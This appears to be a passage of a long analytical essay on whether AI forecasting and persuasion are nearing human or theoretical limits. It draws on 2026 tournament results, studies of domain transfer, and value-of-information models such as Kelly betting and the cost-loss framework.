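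Specific predictions like these are useful because they can be proved wrong. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, counts both among the essay's claims that events have already refuted or soon will. Results from 2026 support this judgment more strongly for persuasion than for forecasting.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

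In late 2025 superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, after adjusting for question difficulty (lower is better). A forecaster whose confidence matched their accuracy would score about 0.101 by being 89% sure of each answer, and about 0.081 by being 91% sure. They extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

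AI systems likely matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning a gap at least as large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the two were equally good. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

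The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this weakens the comparison, because the estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new predictions in the autumn of 2026.

Critics have also questioned what the test measures. Half of the benchmark draws on prediction markets and similar platforms, where the current market price is a good forecast. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and questions whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly combine prices. It adds that some of the market questions, such as whether a July will be the warmest on record, need little more than a database. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake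 in the answer, but *The Copier Line* (2026) provides some support for its objection about prices. That paper found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it.

FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids several of these problems because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. According to *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters with strong records answered 99 questions between January and April 2026. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. They competed against the ten AI systems, or bots, that had done best among 173 on a separate set of questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. The organisers combined each side's ten forecasts into one, using the median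 for yes-or-no questions.

The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. This is 100 times the difference between the two sides' log loss in nats. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table converts the scores listed for each season in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, into the typical ratio between the two sides' probabilities.

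| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for what happened, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, but in neither of the last two. The p-value was 0.247 in the spring, on a one-sided test for a lead by the professionals, and 0.935 in the summer, on a two-sided test. Even so, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

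Results from tournaments open to everyone are more mixed, partly because the bots differ so much. A simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that more elaborate systems held five of the top ten places in the next cup, including first, on 20 August, with the contest still running. De Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, now thought they were close, but regarded these cups as more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

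### Is parity a ceiling or a point on a rising line?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since the best AI systems match teams of trained people but do not clearly beat them. However, the same result would appear if AI were improving steadily and had just reached human level.

The FutureEval scores are consistent with a ceiling but don't establish one, because the tournament is too small to detect anything but a large change. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, then only one more by the summer, which put them almost exactly level with the professionals. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for the change between spring and summer. The summer gap between bots and professionals, with its p-value, implies an uncertainty of about six points in either direction, so the bots could have been several points better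 or worse than the professionals and still have produced this result.

Scores measured against people can also hide progress, because better AI may make the people more accurate too. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so the gap between them and AI could stay near zero for years while both improved. To detect a ceiling, researchers would have to track absolute accuracy on questions of constant difficulty, which is hard when every tournament needs new questions. Published rankings can also mislead. *The Copier Line* found that the superforecasters' published index on ForecastBench fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their underlying score had not changed, because the scale's reference point had moved.

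Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has reached the limit of predictability either. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 70% chance each, and 70 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A better-informed rival might recognise that half of these events have a 95% chance and the other half a 45% chance. The rival would be equally well calibrated but have a better score, about 0.15. No one could tell from the first forecaster's record alone that this improvement was possible.

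There are more direct signs that AI forecasters have room to improve. De Neufville lists some faults that seem fixable, such as failing to read some web pages that people can read, and others that are harder to fix, such as overconfidence and mistakes in applying probability. AI systems can also gather evidence that human forecasters would rarely have time to gather. One system read official results in Amharic for a question about an Ethiopian election. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that built that system, and so is not a neutral judge, though the faults listed reflect badly on the company's product.

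In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, and the version that reasoned for longer before answering scored higher in all eight cases. GPT-5.1, for example, rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points on a scale that compares each bot with the rest. These simple bots were weaker than the leading ones, so the result is better evidence that more reasoning helps bots approach human level than that it helps them surpass it.

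Irreducible error should be as likely to make a forecast too high as too low, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It gives the example of their forecast, in the summer of 2026, that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, that year. Some experts whom Alexander consulted doubt that anything is wrong with the forecasts, and a few years of surprises in one field could share a single cause. Still, a forecaster who corrected for the usual bias would have done better, so at least part of this error was removable.

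AI systems are also weaker on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, and that experts still place it below the best superforecasters. People have shown that better performance on these questions is possible.

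The best evidence that predictive accuracy is near its ceiling is that no one on ForecastBench has demonstrably beaten market prices. Prices combine the knowledge of many traders, so they may leave little error that anyone could remove. But a small advantage over the market would be hard to detect with so few questions. Developers of AI forecasters also report large trading profits (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

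Parity with ten professionals looks more like a stage in AI systems' improvement than a limit on prediction. The systems reached it quickly and still make avoidable mistakes, and there is no particular reason to think that chance rules out better forecasts than ten professionals can make. How much further the systems can improve is unknown. If several new generations of models were much stronger in other ways but no better on comparable questions, the case for a ceiling would become strong.

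### Persuasion

Persuasion also depends on prediction, since a persuader has to anticipate how a listener will respond to an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

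Canvassers raise money for a living and can learn from every refusal, so they have the motive and the feedback to become good at it. A competitor was still almost three times as effective, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained people are close to the limit.

The narrower prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* is still open, because giving to charity is not obviously against a donor's self-interest. A threefold improvement can also be small in absolute terms. If canvassers persuaded two people in a hundred and AI persuaded six, 94 would still refuse. Narayanan may therefore be right that no text can persuade everyone, but tripling the number of donors would still matter a great deal to a charity.

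### How much room is left

Sotala reached a similar view of prediction in general before any of these results existed. The review accepts that prediction has limits, in human societies as in the weather, because noise accumulates, models are imperfect and computing time is finite. But people are not necessarily close to those limits. Sotala concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and that we cannot rule out AI gaining significant real-world capabilities in a relatively short time.

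Much of the argument rests on differences between people. Sotala notes that in a large forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. They worked only a few hours a day, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. Working in teams also improved forecasters' Brier scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year and by 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. These gains are large, given that someone with no knowledge can score 0.25, and they would have been impossible if individual forecasters had been near the limit of what can be predicted.

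The comparison between 300 and 100 days also shows that the chaos formula doesn't describe some human affairs well. If errors about politics doubled every few days, no plausible difference in skill could add 200 days to a forecast. Political events often depend on slower things, such as a government's finances or an election timetable, and a careful forecaster can learn about these while others overlook them.

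Sotala suggests that AI could escape one human limit, the size of the models people can hold in their heads. Research on expert decisions suggests that people's mental simulations involve only about three causes and six steps. One economist used three causes (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, while less expert colleagues named only two and ran no simulation. A computer model can include thousands of variables, but how much the additional ones would help is an open question. The Fragile Families Challenge suggests they may add very little if the data do not contain the causes that matter.

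A firmer limit is how far ahead a forecast can look. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. The questions in the spring FutureEval tournament all resolved within about five months, so the 2026 results don't show how well AI systems forecast several years ahead. No one can quickly test today's systems over such periods, because the events have to happen first.

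A forecaster who cannot predict far ahead can partly make up for it by forecasting again as events unfold. Sotala takes an example from Tetlock and Gardner, who concede that superforecasters might not have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the attacks, it became much easier to forecast the consequences, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban and whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. An AI system that updated its forecasts every hour could therefore gain an advantage over slower rivals, even if it could predict no further ahead than they could.

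## A betting example in which each gain is worth a tenth of the one before

AI systems can probably become more accurate in many fields, but the value of extra accuracy depends on what someone can do with it. In 2022 DragonGod, a writer on LessWrong, used the example of an insurance company to argue that extra accuracy soon becomes worth very little.

DragonGod measured accuracy by the negative logarithm of the error rate, so going from 90% to 99% counts as the same improvement as going from 99% to 99.9%. DragonGod used money to measure real-world capability because people can exchange it for most other means of getting things done. Insurance was a convenient way to turn predictions into money because it works at any level of confidence and with any amount of capital.

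Suppose a policy pays $1,000,000 if some event happens, and the customer will pay at most $100,000 for it. An insurer who is 90% sure that the event won't happen expects to pay out $100,000, and so makes no profit on average. The table shows what happens as the insurer's confidence rises.

| Confidence that the event won't happen | Expected payout | Expected profit | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
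| 90% | $100,000 | $0 | |
| 99% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $99,900 | $900 |

Each gain is a tenth of the one before, and the profit can never exceed the policy's $100,000 price. DragonGod's summary of the example lists gains starting at $900,000, but the first gain in the post's figures is $90,000. The larger figure would be the gain from 0% to 90% confidence, but the insurer wouldn't sell the policy in that range because it would expect to lose money.

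The insurance example covers only prediction, but DragonGod suspected that returns diminish just as sharply for many other mental abilities, such as planning and deduction, and expected strongly superhuman AI to take enormous effort.

### Where the tenfold decline comes from

The insurer's expected profit is a straight line:

profit = $100,000 − $1,000,000 × error rate

Each percentage point the insurer cuts from its error rate adds $10,000, whether errors fall from 10% to 9% or from 1% to zero. Returns diminish on the logarithmic scale because equal steps remove 9 percentage points of error, then 0.9, then 0.09.

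The appropriate scale depends on how much work it takes to improve accuracy. If every nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy said of self-driving cars, the logarithmic scale tracks effort, and the insurer's return on effort falls tenfold with each nine. Scaling laws suggest that the return falls faster. With the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected formula, cutting the removable loss to a tenth takes about 400,000 times as much computing power. Where that loss behaves like an error rate, and methods stay the same, each further nine would multiply the computing power needed by the same factor and earn a tenth as much as the one before.

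Each gain is still worth a tenth of the one before when more policies are sold. Across a million policies, going from 99% to 99.9% is worth $9 billion, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 million. The pattern changes if errors do more than cost a fixed sum each, as when a single mistake ruins a long chain of reasoning. The value of accuracy also follows different curves in other kinds of bet.

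The example also leaves out how an insurer becomes more confident. If one applicant in ten will make a claim and the insurer can't tell which, it breaks even on average. To earn $90,000 a policy, it has to tell applicants apart well enough to find a group in which only one in a hundred will claim, and turn away the riskier ones.

### The lower half of the curve

DragonGod gave a second example, in which returns grow at first. A predictor whose accuracy goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5% to 93.75% halves its error rate, or gains one bit, at each step. Its accuracy rises by 25 points, then 12.5, then 6.25. But a predictor that goes from 6.25% to 12.5% to 25% to 50% gains 6.25 points, then 12.5, then 25. DragonGod treated these as jumps of the same size and concluded that returns might depend on how capable a system already is.

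The conclusion is right, but the two sequences use different scales, since the first halves the share of wrong answers and the second doubles the share of right ones. Going from 6.25% to 12.5% correct only reduces the error rate from 93.75% to 87.5%, which is about a tenth of a bit on the first sequence's scale. Log-odds are symmetric between right and wrong answers, so they can measure both sequences on one scale.

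| Share correct | Odds of being right | Log-odds (base 10) | Points gained per unit of log-odds since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 1:15 | −1.18 | |
| 12.5% | 1:7 | −0.85 | 19 |
| 25% | 1:3 | −0.48 | 34 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0.00 | 52 |
| 75% | 3:1 | 0.48 | 52 |
| 87.5% | 7:1 | 0.85 | 34 |
| 93.75% | 15:1 | 1.18 | 19 |

When log-odds rise in equal steps, the share of correct answers follows an S-shaped curve. The curve's slope at any point is proportional to the share correct multiplied by the share wrong, so each step adds more than the last until half the answers are right, and less after that.

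The insurance table covers only the upper end of this curve. The steps from 1% confidence to 10%, 50%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% are roughly equal in log-odds, and they improve the insurer's expected result by $90,000, $400,000, $400,000, $90,000 and $9,000 respectively. The first three steps only shrink a loss, so an insurer who can decline to sell earns nothing from this policy until its confidence exceeds 90%. The step from 90% to 99% provides 90% of the maximum possible profit.

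### New bets instead of old ones

A commenter objected that a much smarter agent would find new bets on which its confidence could rise from 50% to 99%, and new things to do with matter, rather than pursue small extra gains on existing bets. Another commenter compared this with item response theory, a method in test design that fits an S-shaped curve to each question. As the curve for an easy question flattens, the curve for a harder one steepens. Epoch AI's index of general ability treats whole tests in much the same way.

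Suppose a system succeeds at three tasks 99.9%, 50% and 0.1% of the time, and then improves so that its odds of success on each task become a thousand times higher. Its success rates become 99.9999%, 99.9% and about 50%. The first task gains a tenth of a percentage point while the other two gain almost 50 points each, so someone who watched only the first task would conclude that further improvement was pointless.

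The same reasoning extends to a long series of tasks, each harder than the last by one unit of log-odds. If the system's ability rises by one unit, it succeeds at each task as often as it used to succeed at the next easier one. Once it almost always succeeds at the easiest tasks, every such gain adds about one more success across the series, however capable the system already is. If all the tasks are worth the same, returns are constant. If each task is worth twice as much as the one before it, each gain in ability is eventually worth about twice as much as the last, and if each task is worth half as much, each gain is eventually worth about half as much.

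DragonGod and the critics therefore disagree partly about how many valuable tasks are just beyond a system's present ability. One critic argued that, at any attainable level of ability, far more things are hard to predict than easy. This seems likely, but some of them are hard because of irreducible error, which no amount of ability would remove.

Old ciphers are a small example of a new bet. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve, in six hours, an 1809 coded message from the Napoleonic Wars that had gone unsolved for more than 200 years. To historians, at least, getting better at codes people could already read would not have mattered as much. But reading the message wouldn't make anyone rich, so a newly possible task isn't always a valuable one in DragonGod's terms.

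DragonGod replied that the insurance example was meant to show returns within one domain, and that nobody had established that better prediction in one domain brings better prediction in others. A critic pointed to the value of going from 1% to 99%. DragonGod answered that the question was whether returns could stay constant, so that the step from 99.99% to 99.9999% would be worth as much as the step from 99% to 99.99%.

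That answer defends the example but limits what we can conclude from it. Returns can fall on each task and still stay constant or rise overall, provided that ability spreads to new tasks. The ladder calculation assumes that it does, because it uses a single ability that raises every success rate.

DragonGod described two possibilities. There might be a compact method for predicting almost anything, in which case gains would spread widely. Or general ability might be a collection of separate skills, and a system would have to learn every domain to become exceptional in all of them, which DragonGod thought infeasible. A commenter leaned towards separate skills, because people who practise one thing rarely improve at unrelated things, but asked why an AI that can run in parallel couldn't simply learn every domain.

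### Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others

AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had results on all twelve tests of a public leaderboard in July 2026. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the tests were proxies for paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools, and a simple average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation on these four. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one common factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten tests. Its data came from the same leaderboard operator, so it adds less independent support than its larger sample suggests.

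Such correlations don't prove that learning in one domain helps in another. Developers add data and training for many domains with each release, so newer models would be better at everything even if nothing transferred. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the common factor. Adjusting every test for release date reduced the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero.

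Models also show signs of specialisation that the common factor doesn't capture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis in which a second component distinguished models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the common factor's share of the variation across four tests fell from 92% to 64% after the first reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

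Results from pre-training are clearer, because researchers can train models from scratch under controlled conditions. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that a model's loss on one dataset follows its loss on another along a power law, after subtracting the lowest achievable loss on each. The relationship held across several model designs and depended mainly on the training data. As a model gets better at predicting one kind of text, its loss on other kinds usually falls at a predictable rate.

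### Training on one domain and testing on another

A more direct test is to train a model in one domain and measure how its performance changes in others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Domains Interact*, using reinforcement learning on a small model with four billion parameters. They trained a separate copy on 5,000 problems from each of four domains (mathematics, science, logic and puzzles), then tested every copy on all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

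| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for its logic. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pre-training, so practising almost any kind of reasoning brought that knowledge out. Logic puzzles were probably rarer in its training text, so it had to learn them directly. If so, much of the apparent transfer to mathematics was the model recovering an ability it already had.

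Learning a second domain can also reduce performance on the first. A model trained on science scored 38% on the science test, but fell to 25% after further training on mathematics. When the model was trained on mathematics first and science second, it scored 41%.

Cheng and colleagues saw similar unpredictability in larger models. They trained one model from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. They suggest that reinforcement learning favours strategies that work on the training problems, which helps on tasks that need the same strategies and hurts on tasks that need different ones. In line with this, the trained Qwen model used fewer distinct strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24.

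### Does skill at prediction itself transfer?

These experiments mostly measured problem-solving, whereas DragonGod asked about prediction. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering that question in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave models a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug raises the activity of a specific gene in a specific line of cancer cells, along with results from up to 16 related experiments. They then asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true.

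The hypotheses came from three areas of biology. The researchers trained a model on two areas and tested it on the third, then compared it with an untrained model and with one trained on all three. The table shows the Brier scores. Always answering 50% would give a score of 0.25.

| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on the other two areas | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| How drugs change gene activity | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
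| Which genes cancer cells depend on | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Which genetic variants affect traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training in other areas always helped, but in two of the three areas the model still did no better than always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues divided the improvement into calibration and the ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones. Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration carried over to the new area, but essentially none of the other part did.

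*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also found that a model trained on about 50,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles became better calibrated on unrelated tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning.

Calibration alone would earn DragonGod's insurer nothing. An insurer who knows that 10% of applicants will claim, but can't tell which ones, is perfectly calibrated and breaks even on average. Better calibration would stop the insurer from making bad bets in an unfamiliar market, but finding good ones requires knowledge of that market.

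Broad training may supply some of that knowledge where narrow training doesn't. Igoe and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without any special training. Given one true and one false hypothesis, these models would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 66% for the small model before training and 82% after it was trained on all three areas. The larger models' stated probabilities were so badly calibrated that their Brier scores were worse than 0.25, but a simple correction fitted to known outcomes brought the scores down to about 0.20. These models may have read more biology, or reasoned better about what they had read. Either way, their general improvement helped on a task where narrow training in neighbouring fields had failed.

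A system can also enter new domains without any transfer if its developers train it in each one, as the commenter who asked about learning every domain suggested. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on three domains together scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic, while models trained on one domain each scored 83%, 38% and 88%. One model could learn all three with little loss of accuracy. But someone has to provide problems with known answers in every domain. Igoe and colleagues had 32,000 training examples for each area of biology, whereas an insurer entering a market that nobody had insured before would have no past claims to learn from.

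## Decisions in which better prediction is worth nothing, little or a great deal

In the insurance example, returns fall steeply because every error costs the same fixed sum. The same gain in accuracy has a different value in other decisions. A forecast may be worthless until it is good enough to change what someone does. But a small improvement can be worth a great deal to a gambler who reinvests every win, or to a competitor who only has to be slightly better than everyone else.

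### Forecasts that change nothing

Meteorologists value forecasts with the cost-loss model, in which someone can pay a cost *C* to protect against bad weather or risk a larger loss *L*. Protection saves money on average only when the chance of bad weather exceeds *C*/*L*, so a forecast has value only if it sometimes moves the estimated chance across that threshold.

Suppose frost comes on 20% of spring nights. A fruit grower can heat the orchard for $3,000 a night, and frost destroys $10,000 of fruit if the orchard is unheated, so heating pays when the chance of frost exceeds 30%. Without a forecast, the grower never heats and loses an average of $2,000 a night. A perfect forecast would cut this average to $600, because the grower would heat only on frosty nights. The table shows what imperfect forecasts save, assuming they are right equally often on frosty and frost-free nights.

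| Share correct | Chance of frost after a warning | Average saving per night |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | $0 |
| 60% | 27% | $0 |
| 70% | 37% | $260 |
| 80% | 50% | $640 |
| 90% | 69% | $1,020 |
| 99% | 96% | $1,362 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | $1,396 |

At 60% accuracy, the grower is right to ignore the warnings. The forecast becomes worth using at about 63%, and each percentage point above that is worth $38 a night. The gains at the upper end therefore resemble those in the insurance example. Going from 90% to 99% is worth $342 a night, and going from 99% to 99.9% is worth $34.

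The threshold depends on the user. According to a guide to checking forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, a forecast delivers the largest share of its possible value to users whose ratio of cost to loss equals how often the event happens. If heating cost $2,000, a forecast that is right 80% of the time would deliver 60% of the saving from a perfect one, falling to 46% at $3,000 and nothing at $6,000. An improvement that is useless to one grower may be decisive for another, so as accuracy improves, total value across users should rise more smoothly than the value to any one of them.

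*Quality/value relationships for imperfect weather forecasts in a prototype multistage decision-making model* (Katz and Murphy, 1990) analysed a grower who faces this choice night after night. Forecasts below a threshold of quality were again worthless, but above it each equal gain in quality added more value than the one before, up to perfect forecasts. This is probably because fruit saved tonight can still freeze tomorrow, so a correct forecast tonight is worth more when later forecasts are good too.

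Such models show how a forecast's value can vary with its accuracy, but they are a poor guide to what a real forecast is worth. Doswell and Brooks argue in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* that the relationship between accuracy and value is too complex to work out from theory, and that forecasters have to work with users to measure a forecast's value. A forecast can also fail to change a decision because of its form. De Neufville suspects that using forecasts may now be harder than making accurate ones, since decision-makers usually need to know more than the probability of a single outcome, such as what would make that outcome more or less likely.

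### The first scrap of information

At low accuracy, the frost forecast is worthless because the grower can only heat the orchard or not. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that the first small amount of information can have zero marginal value even when the choice is a matter of degree, as it would be if the grower could light any number of heaters.

Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and someone has to guess a number, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. With no information, the best guess is 0 and the penalty is 1. A tip that is right 51% of the time moves the best guess to 0.02 or −0.02 and lowers the average penalty by 0.0004. A tip that is right 60% of the time lowers it by 0.04. The second tip has ten times the advantage over chance but reduces the penalty a hundred times as much. This is because a weak tip justifies only a small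 change to a decision, and a small change gains very little when the decision was already the best available without the tip.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends the theorem's two main conditions. The information has to improve gradually from nothing, and the best choice has to move smoothly away from a single starting point as the information improves. The second condition fails for someone who is exactly undecided between two options, because any hint settles the choice and so has value immediately. Information also has value from the start if it comes as a small chance of proof instead of a weak hint every time.

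Where the conditions hold, measuring information in different units doesn't change the result. Chade and Schlee show that if the first small amount of information costs anything, buying a little can be worse than buying either none or a lot. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) found a condition on the information alone that makes the first small amount worthless, whatever the decision-maker wants.

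Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, reaches a different conclusion by letting the decision-maker choose the kind of information. Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far it shifts beliefs on average. If the decision-maker gets the most useful information of each amount, returns never increase, and the first small amount always has some value. If the decision-maker gets the least useful kind, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

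In the frost example, an instrument that gave a perfect forecast on one night in ten, and no forecast on the others, would provide a tenth of the information in a perfect nightly forecast and a tenth of the saving, or $140 a night. A nightly forecast that is right 60% of the time provides less than a tenth of the information and saves nothing. A system that predicts perfectly in a few cases, and can identify those cases, may therefore be useful long before one that is slightly better than chance at everything.

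### Reinvesting the winnings

Above the threshold, the grower's savings rise in a straight line because the stakes are the same each night, but a gambler who reinvests can raise the stakes after every win. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire while the bookmaker still offers even odds. Staking everything on each game would maximise the gambler's average winnings but almost certainly lead to ruin eventually. Kelly showed that wealth grows fastest in the long run if the gambler always stakes a fixed fraction of it, equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

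If *p* is the chance of winning, wealth then grows by 1 − *H*(*p*) bits per bet, where one bit is a doubling and *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the bet:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is one bit for a coin toss and zero for a sure thing.

| Chance of winning | Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet (bits) | Long-run gain in wealth per bet |
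|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.03 | 2% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 44% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.92 | 89% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.99 | 98% |

The returns keep rising when accuracy is measured by share correct. Each percentage point adds about 0.003 bits of growth between 50% and 60%, 0.04 bits between 90% and 99%, and 0.08 bits between 99% and 99.9%. The returns fall when accuracy is measured in nines, since the second nine (from 90% to 99%) adds 0.39 bits and the third (from 99% to 99.9%) adds only 0.07. They are constant when accuracy is measured in log loss, because a calibrated gambler's log loss is *H*(*p*) and each bit removed from it adds one bit of growth.

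Compounding can turn small differences in growth into large differences in wealth. *The Kelly Criterion*, a set of notes hosted by Stanford, describes a gambler who starts with $100 and can bet 300 times on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting $1 each time earns $60 on average. Under Kelly's rule, the typical gambler would finish with about $42,000. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds little growth per bet, but after 100 bets it would leave a gambler with about 120 times as much money.

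Nobody could keep this up for long, because at 99% one dollar would grow to more than all the wealth in the world in fewer than 60 bets. Kelly noted that the rule applies only when winnings can be reinvested, and gave the counterexample of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler's average profit is 80 cents a week at 90%, 98 cents at 99% and 99.8 cents at 99.9%, so each extra nine again adds a tenth as much as the one before. Kelly also pointed out that extra betting on a profitable bet drives the odds towards fair ones.

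### A tiny edge used many times

A bettor with a very small advantage can make up for it by betting often. In the late 1980s Richard Grinold, who ran research at the investment firm Barclays Global Investors, proposed a rule that Consilient Observer's *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (2020) describes as skill times opportunity:

performance = skill × √(number of independent bets)

Performance here is the average return above a benchmark divided by how much that return varies. Skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For even-odds bets, this correlation is the share of forecasts that are right minus the share that are wrong, so someone who is right 51% of the time has a skill of 0.02.

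With one bet a year, that person's performance is 0.02, which is barely distinguishable from luck. With 100 bets it is 0.2, and the chance of finishing the year ahead is about 58%. With 10,000 bets it is 2, and the chance is about 98%. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time needs only 100 bets to do as well. The two also do about equally well if they bet one after another and size their bets by Kelly's rule, which would typically multiply either bettor's wealth by more than seven.

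Where possible, it is better to improve skill than to make more bets, because doubling skill has the same effect as making four times as many bets. But making more bets may be much cheaper, especially for AI systems. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* estimates that having AI research every company in the S&P 500 once costs at least $10,000, and that human experts would need at least 1,000 hours.

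The rule's weak point is its assumption that bets are independent. *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha* (Kraut, Michaud and Michaud, 2005) showed that when many bets depend on the same underlying factors, such as interest rates, performance has an upper limit however many stocks a fund holds. If the results of those 10,000 bets had a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, they would be worth about as much as 100 independent bets, and performance would fall from 2 to 0.2. Similarly, if an AI system makes the same mistake about thousands of companies, it has made something closer to one bet than to thousands. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* adds that skill itself varies over time, and proposes estimating performance as average skill divided by that variation.

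Trading costs also bring back the threshold. At even odds, a contract that pays $1 should cost 50 cents. If sellers ask for 51, a trader who is right 51% of the time only breaks even, and making more bets doesn't help.

### Small leads over rivals

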